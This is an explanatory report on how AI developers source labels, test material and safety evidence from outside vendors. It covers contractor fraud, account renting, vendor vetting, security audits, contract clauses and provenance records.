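# Outside Contractors and Unverified Sourcing in AI Training Labels, Test Material and Safety Evidence

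## What developers buy from outside and why it is hard to check

AI developers are companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They make only part of their training and testing material themselves and buy much of the rest from vendors. The vendors pay contract workers, usually by the task or the hour, to produce it.

The most familiar purchase is the label, a human judgement or written answer attached to a piece of data, which developers use to train or grade a model. For example, a doctor might mark which of two chatbot replies to a worried parent is safer, or a lawyer might write an ideal answer for a model to imitate. Developers also buy test material: questions, answer keys, grading code, simulated workplaces where a model has to carry out a task, and the scores of people who took the same test. Finally, they buy evidence about how a model behaves. Some of it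 comes from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model fail or cause harm so that the developer learns of weaknesses before release. The rest comes from outside evaluators, organisations that test a model or review the developer's own evidence about it.

With each purchase, the developer receives a file and a description of how it was made. Anyone can open the file, so most of the difficulty is in checking the description.

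### The path of one label

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media, reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies for an OpenAI programme known internally as Project Lily. A leak makes it possible to trace most of what happens to a label in this programme. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

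Reviewers steer the chatbot towards what OpenAI considers better replies, with less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the same reporting. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, organises the work for OpenAI through a recruiting firm, Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the leak.

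The reviewer then opens a conversation and a summary of the user's earlier exchanges with ChatGPT. OpenAI's software has tried to remove names, addresses and phone numbers from the conversation. The reviewer writes down what the user wanted, criticises several versions of the reply, and scores them from one to seven.

A second worker may review the result. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors on OpenAI projects whose job is to review other contractors. Some projects split the work further. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* profiles Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who belongs to a Mercor team of 40 that writes prompts about invented social-work cases. Another team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information.

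Workers in such a chain may not know who the buyer is. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report from 凤凰网, describes a writer identified as Katya, who first heard of Mercor through a Crossing Hurdles advertisement. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria, and her work was then passed on for review. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. If she had noticed a problem with the data, she could have told a supervisor at the vendor, but not the company that was about to train on it.

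Developers use preference labels, which mark which of two or more answers is better, to train a reward model. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, explains in its account of Mercor's products that this second model learns to predict human preferences. The Insider notes that the leaked material does not show which model the Lily ratings train, so what follows is the standard method and may differ from OpenAI's.

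Suppose a reviewer gave reply A a six and reply B a three. The developer can record this as "A beats B". The reward model assigns each reply a number, r, and turns the difference into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, a worker has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and a reply that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers use this method because it can cover a great many replies that no person ever reads, but this also means that a fault in the labels can affect much of the chatbot's training.

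How far bad labels distort a reward model depends on the kind of fault. If careful workers would choose answer A over answer B nine times in ten, A's lead in the model's scores settles at about 2.2. Flipping one label in ten at random shrinks that lead to about 1.5. If careful workers find two answers equally good, random flips leave their scores level. But if one worker in ten pastes both answers into a chatbot that always picks the longer one, the longer answer wins 55 times in 100, and the reward model learns a slight preference for length that buying more labels from the same workers does not correct.

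### How test material and reports reach a release decision

After training a model, the developer has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. To help decide, staff test the model. Grading code, or another model working from a rubric (a written list of criteria for an answer), scores the responses. Staff then compare the score with an earlier model's, with that of human experts, or with a danger threshold they set in advance. A mistake in the purchased material shifts the comparison. A faulty answer key can make a capable model look weak, and if the test is about writing malware, underrating the model is worse than overrating it. If the people who supplied the human comparison scores rushed, the model looks stronger than it is.

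A single benchmark score can depend on thousands of human judgements. According to Contrary Research, about 100 experts built the first version of APEX, a benchmark of professional tasks that Mercor launched in October 2025. It had 200 cases and an average of 29 grading criteria per task, or about 5,800 criteria in total. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 64.2%, and anyone who quotes that figure relies on somebody having got each criterion right. Mercor also sells training data to OpenAI and other developers whose models such a benchmark ranks. Readers of the ranking should know this, though it is not evidence that the benchmark is biased.

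At this stage, the developer has outside reports as well as scores. A red team lists the attacks that worked. An evaluator describes what the model managed to do and the test conditions, including the model version, the tools available, the length of the test, and whether the safety filters were on. The developer's staff then summarize the scores and reports for decision-makers. The summary may reduce the outside findings to a single line, such as "outside testers found no serious weakness", and move the conditions needed to interpret it to an appendix or omit them.

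### Why developers buy, and how much

The most obvious reason developers hire outside contractors is expertise, since few companies would keep doctors, reporters, winemakers and songwriters on staff to train and test models. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now tests chatbots through Mercor with situations from her own practice. She steps in when an answer is misleading or alarmist. Developers also want journalists for their expertise. *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (Reuters Institute) describes their job as editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

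Developers also buy volume and speed. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled. Days after that, Mercor offered her another project, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. A developer can start and drop work this quickly only because another company maintains the workforce.

Developers buy evaluations from outside for independence, since a developer's verdict on its own model convinces few people outside the company. Independence can matter for labels as well. Contrary Research reports that when Meta took a 49% stake in the vendor Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI and Google stopped working with Scale because Meta competes with both.

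An internal document that Cox obtained puts the workforce on some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand contractors. Most other figures come from vendors with something to sell, or from reports on their finances. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* reports that Mercor has more than 100,000 freelancers, and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, gives the same number in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. He also claims that developers want three to four times as much as Mercor can supply. Far fewer people work on an ordinary day. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), citing the company for the payments, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, which buys little more than an hour at Mercor's advertised average rate of $111 an hour, so a good part of this workforce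 must be fitting the work around something else.

The $4 million claim can be checked against a financial document. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and that roughly two thirds of revenue goes to contractors. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, so Mercor's figure looks about right. *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported the company's November announcement that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

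Mercor has large rivals. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, puts Micro1's gross revenue at $500 million a year, up from $100 million eight months earlier, and Handshake's at more than $1 billion. These figures include the workers' pay. The six largest Chinese developers also buy from US data-labelling firms, spending about $500 million a year, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

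Estimates of the whole trade's size deserve less confidence. Gold quotes an analyst at PitchBook, a financial-data firm, who valued it at $17 billion or more in February 2026. Contrary Research cites a forecast in which data labelling reaches $17.1 billion only in 2030. The two figures presumably measure different things. Several developers share the same few suppliers, though. When Mercor confirmed a data breach, Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers.

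### Five ways the work can fail

A check that catches one kind of failure will often miss the others, so it pays to keep them apart.

Fabrication means presenting work as something it is not, such as selling chatbot output as human judgement or reporting a test result that nobody obtained. Cox found that vendors working for OpenAI have dismissed contractors for using AI to do their tasks. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a long article on Chinese data companies, includes unconfirmed reports that fabrication also involves experts, who vouch for synthetic data.

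Workers can make careless errors without any deceit, because they misread the instructions or have too little time. Sometimes the buyer creates that time pressure. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist identified as Victoria says the buyer sharply cut the time for each task, while workers lost their pay for any task that ran over.

Provenance is the record of who made a piece of material, when, from what, and with what right to pass it on. It can be false or missing even when the work is excellent. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI asked contractors to turn real jobs from their own careers into tasks for AI, and to remove confidential material themselves. Legal experts warned that this relies heavily on each contractor's judgment of what is confidential. Foody has acknowledged that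 trade secrets could be compromised, given how much work people submit, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. A buyer may also not know who else holds the same data. Micro1, for example, can sell some of what it makes to several customers, Inc. Russia reports.

One contractor told Cox that they deliberately sabotaged the work, either by choosing answers at random or by picking the worst one. They doubted this made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating answers. The arithmetic of reward models supports that doubt for one person acting alone, but would not for a group that pushed ratings in one direction.

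Lastly, a test may not have run under the stated conditions, even if everyone involved was honest and skilled. For example, the report may describe a machine as cut off from the internet when it had a live connection, or the testers may have had a different version of the model from the one the developer released. The result is then true of a different setup from the one the test was meant to cover. Cyber tests carry a further danger, because a model told to attack a simulated target may reach a real one.

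### Attestation and verification

These failures arise because the seller knows more than the buyer. The worker knows whether she read both answers before choosing, and the vendor knows how many of its reviewers objected, but the developer sees only the scores, such as a six and a three.

To check a physician's ranking of two diagnoses, a developer needs another physician to read the same two diagnoses, which takes about as long and costs about as much. Software is the exception, because a program either runs or it doesn't. According to the 凤凰网 report, a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy has no such objective test, and AI companies have paid billions of dollars to have professionals write down standards instead. Developers therefore spend the most on human judgement in fields where it is expensive to check. A cruder check is to train a model with and without a purchased batch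 and compare the results. Some developers now do this, according to 硅星人Pro, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be bad. The comparison can expose a useless batch, but it can't establish who wrote it.

The buyer therefore relies on what the supplier tells it. An attestation is a supplier's statement that something is true, given without the means to check it. Verification means that the buyer, or someone the buyer has reason to trust, examines the work itself or a record that the supplier could not easily have invented. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models to complete projects and that it enforces the ban. It may enforce the ban very well, but a developer cannot tell from this statement how many people break it.

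Attestations also seem better supported as they pass from worker to vendor to developer. Suppose a worker confirms that her answers are her own. The vendor, holding thousands of such confirmations, assures the developer that experts wrote the data, and the developer's published account of its model mentions expert-written data. All three may be sincere, but the reader sees assurances from two companies when the only evidence for each answer is the word of the worker who submitted it.

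Vendors do verify some things. Contrary Research reports that Mercor's new contractors go through an identity check and a background check before they can log any hours. These checks can confirm that a real person signed up under her own name. Unless someone checks her later work too, the only evidence that she answered the questions herself, without using a friend or a chatbot, is again her word.

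## Choosing a supplier and writing the contract

A developer has the most leverage over a vendor before it signs a contract. It can ask who will do the work, who else will handle it, who owns the company and how the company protects secrets, and it can choose another vendor if the answers are poor. Dropping the vendor becomes much harder once a training schedule depends on its deliveries.

### Checking who the workers are

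Vendors do much of their checking when a worker signs up. On platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier, workers give their name, address, phone number, ID and tax details and set up a payment account, according to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch. Some jobs require more. The Tynan Files, a technology journalist's newsletter, describes an Outlier vacancy that paid slightly more than fast-food wages and asked for a degree from a "Top 50" university, a CV, a grade average, a background check, a short video interview and an exam.

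An account can change hands after its owner has passed all of these checks. AlgorithmWatch's reporters found Facebook and WhatsApp groups in which people buy, sell and rent accounts. Posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome, the reporters dealt with a man they call Felix, who had a Kenyan phone number. Felix wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. To appear to be in Spain, he used a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a home internet connection. He avoided an ordinary VPN because platforms know the addresses that commercial VPNs use and block them. A confirmation message arrived on Bartolome's Spanish phone, and the reporters stopped when Outlier's system asked for his photo ID.

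If Bartolome had uploaded his ID, Outlier could have verified the name, document and phone number on file without learning that Felix would do the work.

The trade exists largely because platforms pay according to local wages, so the same task earns more on a Canadian account than on a Kenyan one. The account's owner and the person doing the work share the earnings. When the reporters advertised for workers and offered 40% of an account's earnings, one man replied that the Canadian whose account he was using gave him 50%. The vendor pays the registered owner as usual and can't see the later split.

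AlgorithmWatch's evidence shows that people rent accounts, but it gives little idea of how many. Felix claimed to set up ten accounts a day, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Another seller took $100 from the reporters and never handed over the promised account. A third contact complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so some of the platform's checks evidently work. The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that registered workers did their own tasks. It gave no direct answer, but said that every worker passes an identity check and that it uses behavioural signals to find and deactivate suspicious accounts.

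A developer should therefore ask what the vendor checks after sign-up. For example, the vendor can ask workers to appear on camera at unpredictable times and compare their faces with the ID on file. An account owner who stays near a computer can still pass this check and then hand the session back to the renter, but the checks make renting out an account more trouble. Paying by skill instead of by country would remove one motive for renting, but it would cost the vendor more.

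### What happened in Scale's work for Google

In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents from Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was meant to have specialists train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's account of the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with what the documents describe as spam: gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

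A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that Scale ran no background checks and that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. The team that assigned workers once sent this manager's group 800 spammers. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid and that some came back by using a VPN after Scale removed them.

Scale's managers also tried to shut out whole countries. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya, Venezuela and other countries. Country bans exclude honest specialists along with spammers, and anyone with a residential proxy can get round them. They may also lead more people to buy accounts. AlgorithmWatch suggests that so many of its contacts were Kenyan because Scale's other platform, Remotasks, had employed many people in Kenya before leaving in March 2024.

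A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the documents showed safeguards that removed spam before anything reached customers. The two accounts are compatible, since Scale could have received a great deal of spam and filtered most of it out. Neither account establishes how much spam reached Google. Landymore wonders whether it explains the errors in Google's AI search summaries but gives no evidence of a link.

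A developer considering a vendor with this history should ask what share of submissions the vendor rejected last month, and how much of the work that passed was then rejected by a second reviewer. A vendor that can't answer the second question doesn't know how well its filter works.

Credentials are easier to check than authorship, because universities and licensing bodies keep their own records. A scanned diploma is weak evidence, since anyone with image-editing software can alter one. The vendor should confirm the degree with the university, or look up a doctor or lawyer in the public register. The developer can then repeat the check on a random sample of workers. If one worker in five has a false credential, a sample of 20 will include none of them only about 1% of the time. If the figure is one in 20, that chance rises to about 36%, so a clean result is strong evidence against widespread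 fraud but not against a small amount of it.

The sample has to come from the accounts that completed the developer's tasks. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. Casilli, a sociologist of digital labour, is openly hostile to Scale, and his description of its business as a kind of Ponzi scheme goes well beyond this evidence. But checking a vendor's staff list would not detect the practice he describes, because the listed experts could all be real without having done the work.

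### Subcontractors and conflicts of interest

A developer may sign with one company and receive work from several. OpenAI's work with Mercor involves a separate recruiting firm, and Scale finds workers through Outlier and Remotasks. Each company may have its own checks, pay rates and security. The developer should ask for the name of every firm that recruits, manages or reviews workers on its project, and the countries where the work takes place. No vendor can list the people working through rented accounts, because it doesn't know about them.

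The vendor's owners matter too, because a developer's label orders reveal a lot about its work. A request for thousands of tax problems suggests that the developer's model is bad at tax. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). When Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale, rival developers worried that Meta would learn their research priorities and plans. Fortune (2025) reported that Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, left to join Meta's AI effort but kept his seat on Scale's board.

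Google had the most work to move away from Scale. Reuters' sources said Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Google had been looking for other suppliers for more than a year, and it spoke to several of Scale's competitors in the week of the Meta deal. The way labelling contracts are usually structured allowed it to leave quickly.

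Meta's stake in Scale was probably only part of OpenAI's reason for leaving. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI had decided to pull back several months before the deal. OpenAI's finance chief then said publicly that the company would continue to use Scale as one of many vendors. Less than a week later, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale.

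Scale's competitors quickly presented themselves as neutral. The chief executive of Turing told Reuters that neutrality was now essential, and the head of Handshake said that demand had tripled overnight. Both companies were selling to the customers Scale was losing. An independent vendor may still work for several rival developers at once, and its workers may switch from one developer's tasks to another's on the same day. In the blog post *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, the analyst Buteau argues that this exposure gives developers a reason to keep their most sensitive work in-house.

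A developer can ask the vendor for separate teams and computer systems, and test whether workers on one project can open another's files, but it can't test what a manager remembers. The contract should therefore require the vendor to tell the developer about any change of ownership or new investment from a competitor, and let the developer leave without penalty if either happens. The developer also needs a second supplier ready, or it won't be able to use that right.

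A supplier can also leak secrets without having a conflict of interest. Later in June 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reported that Business Insider had found that Scale left confidential training material for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit.

### What a security certificate covers

Vendors often show customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report to reassure them about security. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, runs the SOC framework. According to TechInformed, citing the AICPA, the report covers a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A control is a routine safeguard, such as cancelling a worker's login on the day they leave.

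The company being audited describes its system and collects evidence, such as policies, access logs and records of staff departures, often using compliance software. An independent accounting firm then tests the controls, for instance by choosing 25 departures and checking when each login stopped working, and gives its opinion. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months. Vendors may also hold a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

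None of this establishes whether a doctor wrote the answers sold as a doctor's. "Processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, not whether the labels are good. A vendor with excellent logs could pass even if a chatbot wrote its labels.

A developer reading the report also has to trust that the auditor did the tests. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a US start-up that sells compliance software, of faking much of the process. In *Delve*, the writer alleged that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and that its "US-based auditors" were Indian certification firms behind American shell companies. DeepDelver is a former Delve client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

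Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says that it only provides software, that licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. It attributes similar wording across reports to standard frameworks, and calls its pre-written board minutes and policies templates for customers to correct.

In the later statement *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers for the inconvenience and conceded that the company had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. He offered free repeat audits, said that Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, and halted any automation that touched the auditors' work. He also accused the anonymous writer of buying the product under false pretences, stealing internal data and running a smear campaign.

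Removing audit firms suggests that Delve had found some of them inadequate, but these changes don't amount to an admission of fraud. The alleged theft doesn't settle whether the documents are genuine, since real documents can be stolen. In Delve's own account, the customer gets a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. A company normally writes the description of its own system, so this isn't improper in itself, but it would be if the draft already contained the auditor's conclusions.

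The dispute reached companies that supply AI developers. LiteLLM, which makes gateway software that connects programs to AI models, had advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled that certification. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would seek new certificates through another platform and was looking for independent auditors. He did not mention Delve. Inc. reports that other Delve clients, including Lovable and 11x, announced that they were leaving.

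IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that a buyer who relied on a false report may be held responsible for the consequences. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a lawyers' note, recommends asking which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. For a labelling vendor, the developer should find out whether the report covers the platform where contract workers open the developer's files, and not just the head office's email. It should also look up the audit firm's licence and contact the firm using details from the public register rather than the report. This will reveal an invented auditor, but not whether a real auditor signed the report without checking the vendor's systems.

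### The contract, clause by clause

Vetting assesses a vendor only as it is when it applies, so the contract has to cover later work by people the vendor may not have hired yet. A contract for a cyber test also needs written limits on what the testers may attack.

A *warranty of origin* is the vendor's promise that the people it described made the material in the way it described, and that the vendor has the right to pass on any files those people used. If the promise is false, the vendor has broken the contract. The developer should also agree on a remedy in advance, such as a refund or a replacement batch, because it would struggle to show that one bad batch among hundreds had damaged a model. The warranty is still an attestation, so a vendor deceived by its own workers will sign it in good faith, and the developer gets nothing until somebody discovers the deception. If the contract limits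 compensation to the price of the batch, the compensation won't cover retraining the model.

*Rules on AI use* have to define what counts. A ban on "using AI" leaves a worker unsure about spellcheckers, search engines with written summaries, and translation. An internal document that Cox obtained is more precise. It forbids reviewers on OpenAI projects to use AI for reviewing or writing comments, and names Grammarly and AI translation as examples. A precise rule lets the vendor dismiss someone without a long argument about what the rule meant. But a good chemist who writes awkward English may need the tools such a rule forbids, and the rule can't stop a worker from reading a chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it in.

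With a *subcontractor clause*, the developer can approve each subcontractor before it joins the project and require it to accept the same terms as the vendor. If subcontractors don't have to accept those terms, a vendor might owe the developer two years of work records while the firm that employs the reviewers deletes the records after a month. The clause covers only companies that the vendor discloses, and it has no effect on a worker who has privately rented an account to somebody else.

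*Retained work records* make a later investigation possible. Useful records include each task's start and end times, the drafts, the version of the instructions, and a code that links all of one worker's labels without revealing the worker's name. With that code, a developer that catches one person cheating can find and remove everything else that person submitted. The records must be kept for as long as the developer may train on the data, since a fault can take months to show up in a model.

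Collecting detailed work records intrudes on workers. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, workers for Scale describe constant monitoring through Hubstaff, a program that could take screenshots of the websites they visited. A source at Scale said the company used Hubstaff to pay people accurately, not to actively monitor them. Even screenshots don't show what a worker does on a second device, so a developer should ask only for the records it will use.

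*Audit rights* allow the developer, or somebody it appoints, to inspect those records and speak to workers. The developer should choose both the auditor and the sample, because a vendor that chooses them can pick a sympathetic firm and show it only the best team. Vendors can reasonably resist audits because their systems also hold other customers' secrets, but the two sides can address this by keeping each customer's records separate from the start. Audit rights have little value if the developer never uses them, and even a thorough auditor will only find what the vendor recorded.

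*Acceptance tests* tie payment to quality by letting the developer examine a batch before paying and send it back. Buteau recommends comparing vendors by the cost of each accepted task instead of the hourly rate. Suppose two workers each finish four tasks an hour. One earns $40 and all four pass, so each accepted task costs $10. The other earns $12 and only one passes, so that task costs $12, before counting the reviewer's time. But the vendor will aim at whatever the test measures, so if fluent chatbot answers pass, the developer will end up paying for them.

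An *incident notice* clause requires the vendor to report problems within a fixed time, perhaps two days. It should cover more than "security incidents", because the developer also needs to hear about shared accounts, a change of owner, and every worker removed for using AI. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Each of them had probably submitted work before being caught, and the notice should identify that work so that the developer can remove it before training. The vendor can't report problems it hasn't noticed, however. Business Insider's reporters brought Scale's open documents to public attention.

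### Pay and working conditions

Developers have a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to care how a vendor treats its workers, because workers who lose money by being careful will be less careful. One worker told Bianet they were not paid for time beyond the limit on a task, which in effect penalizes slow reading.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* records accusations of underpayment and wage theft at the companies that manage gig work for AI. Workers told The Guardian that Scale made them do repeated, unpaid interviews with an AI system to qualify for some assignments. Scale is also accused, in ongoing litigation, of advertising high pay and then offering much less. A source at the company said that rates changed only if workers chose a lower-paid project.

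Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* gives a different account, citing an anonymous survey of more than 5,000 Remotasks workers in which nearly 75% rated their experience four or five out of five. It also describes round-the-clock support and a "speak up" hotline for anonymous complaints. A vendor's survey of people who still work for it probably misses many of those who left unhappy, so it is weak evidence about the complaints. A developer could write the hotline into a contract and test it by calling.

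The contract can set a minimum hourly rate after all deductions and require the vendor to pay workers for time spent on training, qualifying interviews and corrections. It can also forbid the vendor from withholding pay when a task takes longer than planned. A hotline should reach the developer as well as the vendor, so that someone like Katya, who knew her buyer only as "the client", can report faulty data to the company training on it.

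Even a good pay rate may not reach the person doing the work. If a vendor pays $30 an hour to an account whose owner passes on 40%, the worker gets $12, even though the vendor's payroll will show full compliance.

### Why a ban deters some workers and not others

Mercor told Cox that when it confirms a worker used AI to complete a task, it immediately removes them from the project. The effect of that threat depends on what the worker would lose.

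Suppose a task pays $25. It takes 30 minutes to do honestly, or five minutes with a chatbot, and the vendor has a 10% chance of catching each faked task. When it catches one, it refuses to pay for that task and removes the worker, who keeps the money already earned. If p is the chance of being caught, a cheat can expect to submit 1/p tasks in all, and to be paid for all but the last:

expected paid tasks = (1 − p) / p = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

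That is $225 for about 50 minutes' work. An honest worker earns about $42 in the same time.

But the honest worker still has a job. After four and a half hours, she has also earned $225, and from then on she is ahead of a cheat who has no other work. Better detection brings that moment forward:

| Chance of catching each faked task | Expected earnings from faking | Time spent faking | Honest work needed to earn the same |
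|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,225 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 24.5 hours |
| 5% | $475 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 9.5 hours |
| 10% | $225 | 50 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 25% | $75 | 20 minutes | 1.5 hours |

Removal therefore does little to deter a worker who expects the project to end that afternoon rather than last for weeks. People who have seen a project stop after two days, as Katya's first one did, have good reason to earn what they can while the work lasts.

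Other work weakens the threat further, because a cheat can spend the remaining hours earning money elsewhere. If she can earn w dollars an hour in another job, honest work pays better only when the project will last longer than H hours:

H = (225 − 5w/6) / (50 − w)

With another job at $20 an hour, H is about 7 hours. At $40 an hour, it is about 19, which is more than two full working days. At $50 an hour, the same as the honest rate, no such H exists, because the cheat stays about $183 ahead however long the project lasts. A removed worker is in this position if she can join another vendor at the same rate or return through a rented account. It also matters whether the vendor removes her from one project or from all of them.

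These sums leave out conscience, pride in the work and the fear of a bad reference, and plenty of people would do the job properly even if nobody checked. They also assume that a contractor who cheats knows the chance of being caught. One dismissed contractor told Cox that they had "just needed a little boost", which suggests they hadn't worked out the odds.

A vendor could make cheating less profitable by holding back pay. Suppose it pays for tasks in batches of 20, and pays nothing for a batch if it catches a fake in it. A worker who fakes all 20 has about a 12% chance of going undetected, so her expected earnings fall to $61. She would spend about 44 minutes on average, and she could earn $37 in that time by working honestly, so faking still pays about two thirds more per minute. An honest worker whom the vendor wrongly accuses could lose $500, the pay for ten hours' work.

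The alternative is to make the job worth keeping. If the vendor guarantees 40 hours, an honest worker earns $2,000. A worker who could earn $40 an hour elsewhere would then lose about $208 by cheating, whereas she would have gained on a one-day project. The developer would have to give up some of its freedom to cancel work at short notice, which is one of the reasons it hired a vendor. Cheating also becomes more tempting again as the guaranteed hours run out, so reviewers should check the last few batches most closely.

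## Tracing where purchased material came from

A warranty of origin lets a developer claim compensation if a vendor's description of its material is false. But to find that out, the developer needs a record it can check with someone outside the vendor, such as the company that originally made a purchased spreadsheet.

### What the record should contain

*SetGo* (2026) presents a tool for documenting scientific datasets. The tool records the data files, the steps that changed them, and the people or computer systems that carried out each step. This structure follows a general provenance model from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards. With each file, the tool stores a checksum, a long number computed from the file's contents. Changing one cell of a spreadsheet produces a different checksum, so anyone with the old number can tell that the file has changed.

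Material from a vendor also needs dates, a list of tools, the source documents, and evidence of permission to use them. The invented record below is for a task in which a model must explain why a haulage company's delivery costs rose in March.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Task 417: a workbook, a manager's request and a rubric |
| Maker | Worker W-2291, a cost analyst at the haulage company from 2021 to 2024 |
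| Dates | Workbook: April 2023. Task: 4 March 2026 |
| Tools | Excel; the vendor's redaction software; no chatbot |
| Source documents | The company's delivery-cost workbook for March 2023; the manager's email asking for it |
| Permission | Letter from the company's finance director, 20 February 2026, allowing training and private testing but not publication |
| Changes | 4 March: W-2291 replaced customer names with codes. 6 March: W-2291 rescaled all prices. 9 March: reviewer R-88 corrected a fuel formula |
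| Checksums | One for the original workbook and one for each later version |

The haulage company keeps the original workbook, so the developer never sees the customers' names. If the developer doubts the worker's story, it can ask the company to compute the checksum of its copy. A match is good evidence that the worker started from that exact file, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that they didn't, because opening and saving a workbook can change its checksum without changing any figures.

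Later changes matter as much as the origin. If the reviewer's correction on 9 March changed the right answer and nobody updated the rubric, the developer would mark correct answers wrong and, without the entry recording that correction, would struggle to find out why.

A vendor could still fabricate provenance records just before an audit. To rule this out, it can send the developer a checksum of each record on the day someone creates or changes it. The developer can then check whether anyone has altered the record since, but not whether the original was accurate.

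The full eight-field record is for items that use somebody else's documents, which the worker may have had no right to sell. Filling it in for every preference label would be impractical. If a worker only compares two chatbot replies, the work records that the contract requires are enough, as long as they also identify the conversation.

### Real files from old jobs

*Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) relays a January report by WIRED, which had reviewed internal documents and presentations. WIRED reported that OpenAI was working with the vendor Handshake AI and asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. Outlook Business adds that contractors had to supply both the manager's original request and the finished work.

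According to the news site Storyboard18, OpenAI wanted Word documents, PDFs, presentations, spreadsheets and code repositories. In a company presentation, OpenAI asked for the files themselves, not summaries. It gave contractors a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help them remove confidential material.

The three accounts describe the purpose differently. Abdullahi mentions testing models, Storyboard18 mentions training them, and Outlook Business mentions both. The difference matters to the files' owners because a model can reproduce passages from its training data. An employer might let a developer use a report as a private test question but not as training data.

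OpenAI had a good reason to want real files. Someone who invents a spreadsheet task usually plants an error and knows where it is. A real workbook may have a hidden sheet, unexplained abbreviations and a total someone typed in by hand years ago. The manager's request may also leave out much of what was wanted. A developer that tests only on invented tasks may not learn until after release that its model can't handle these problems. The finished file also gives the developer something to compare the model's answer with, although employers accept plenty of poor work.

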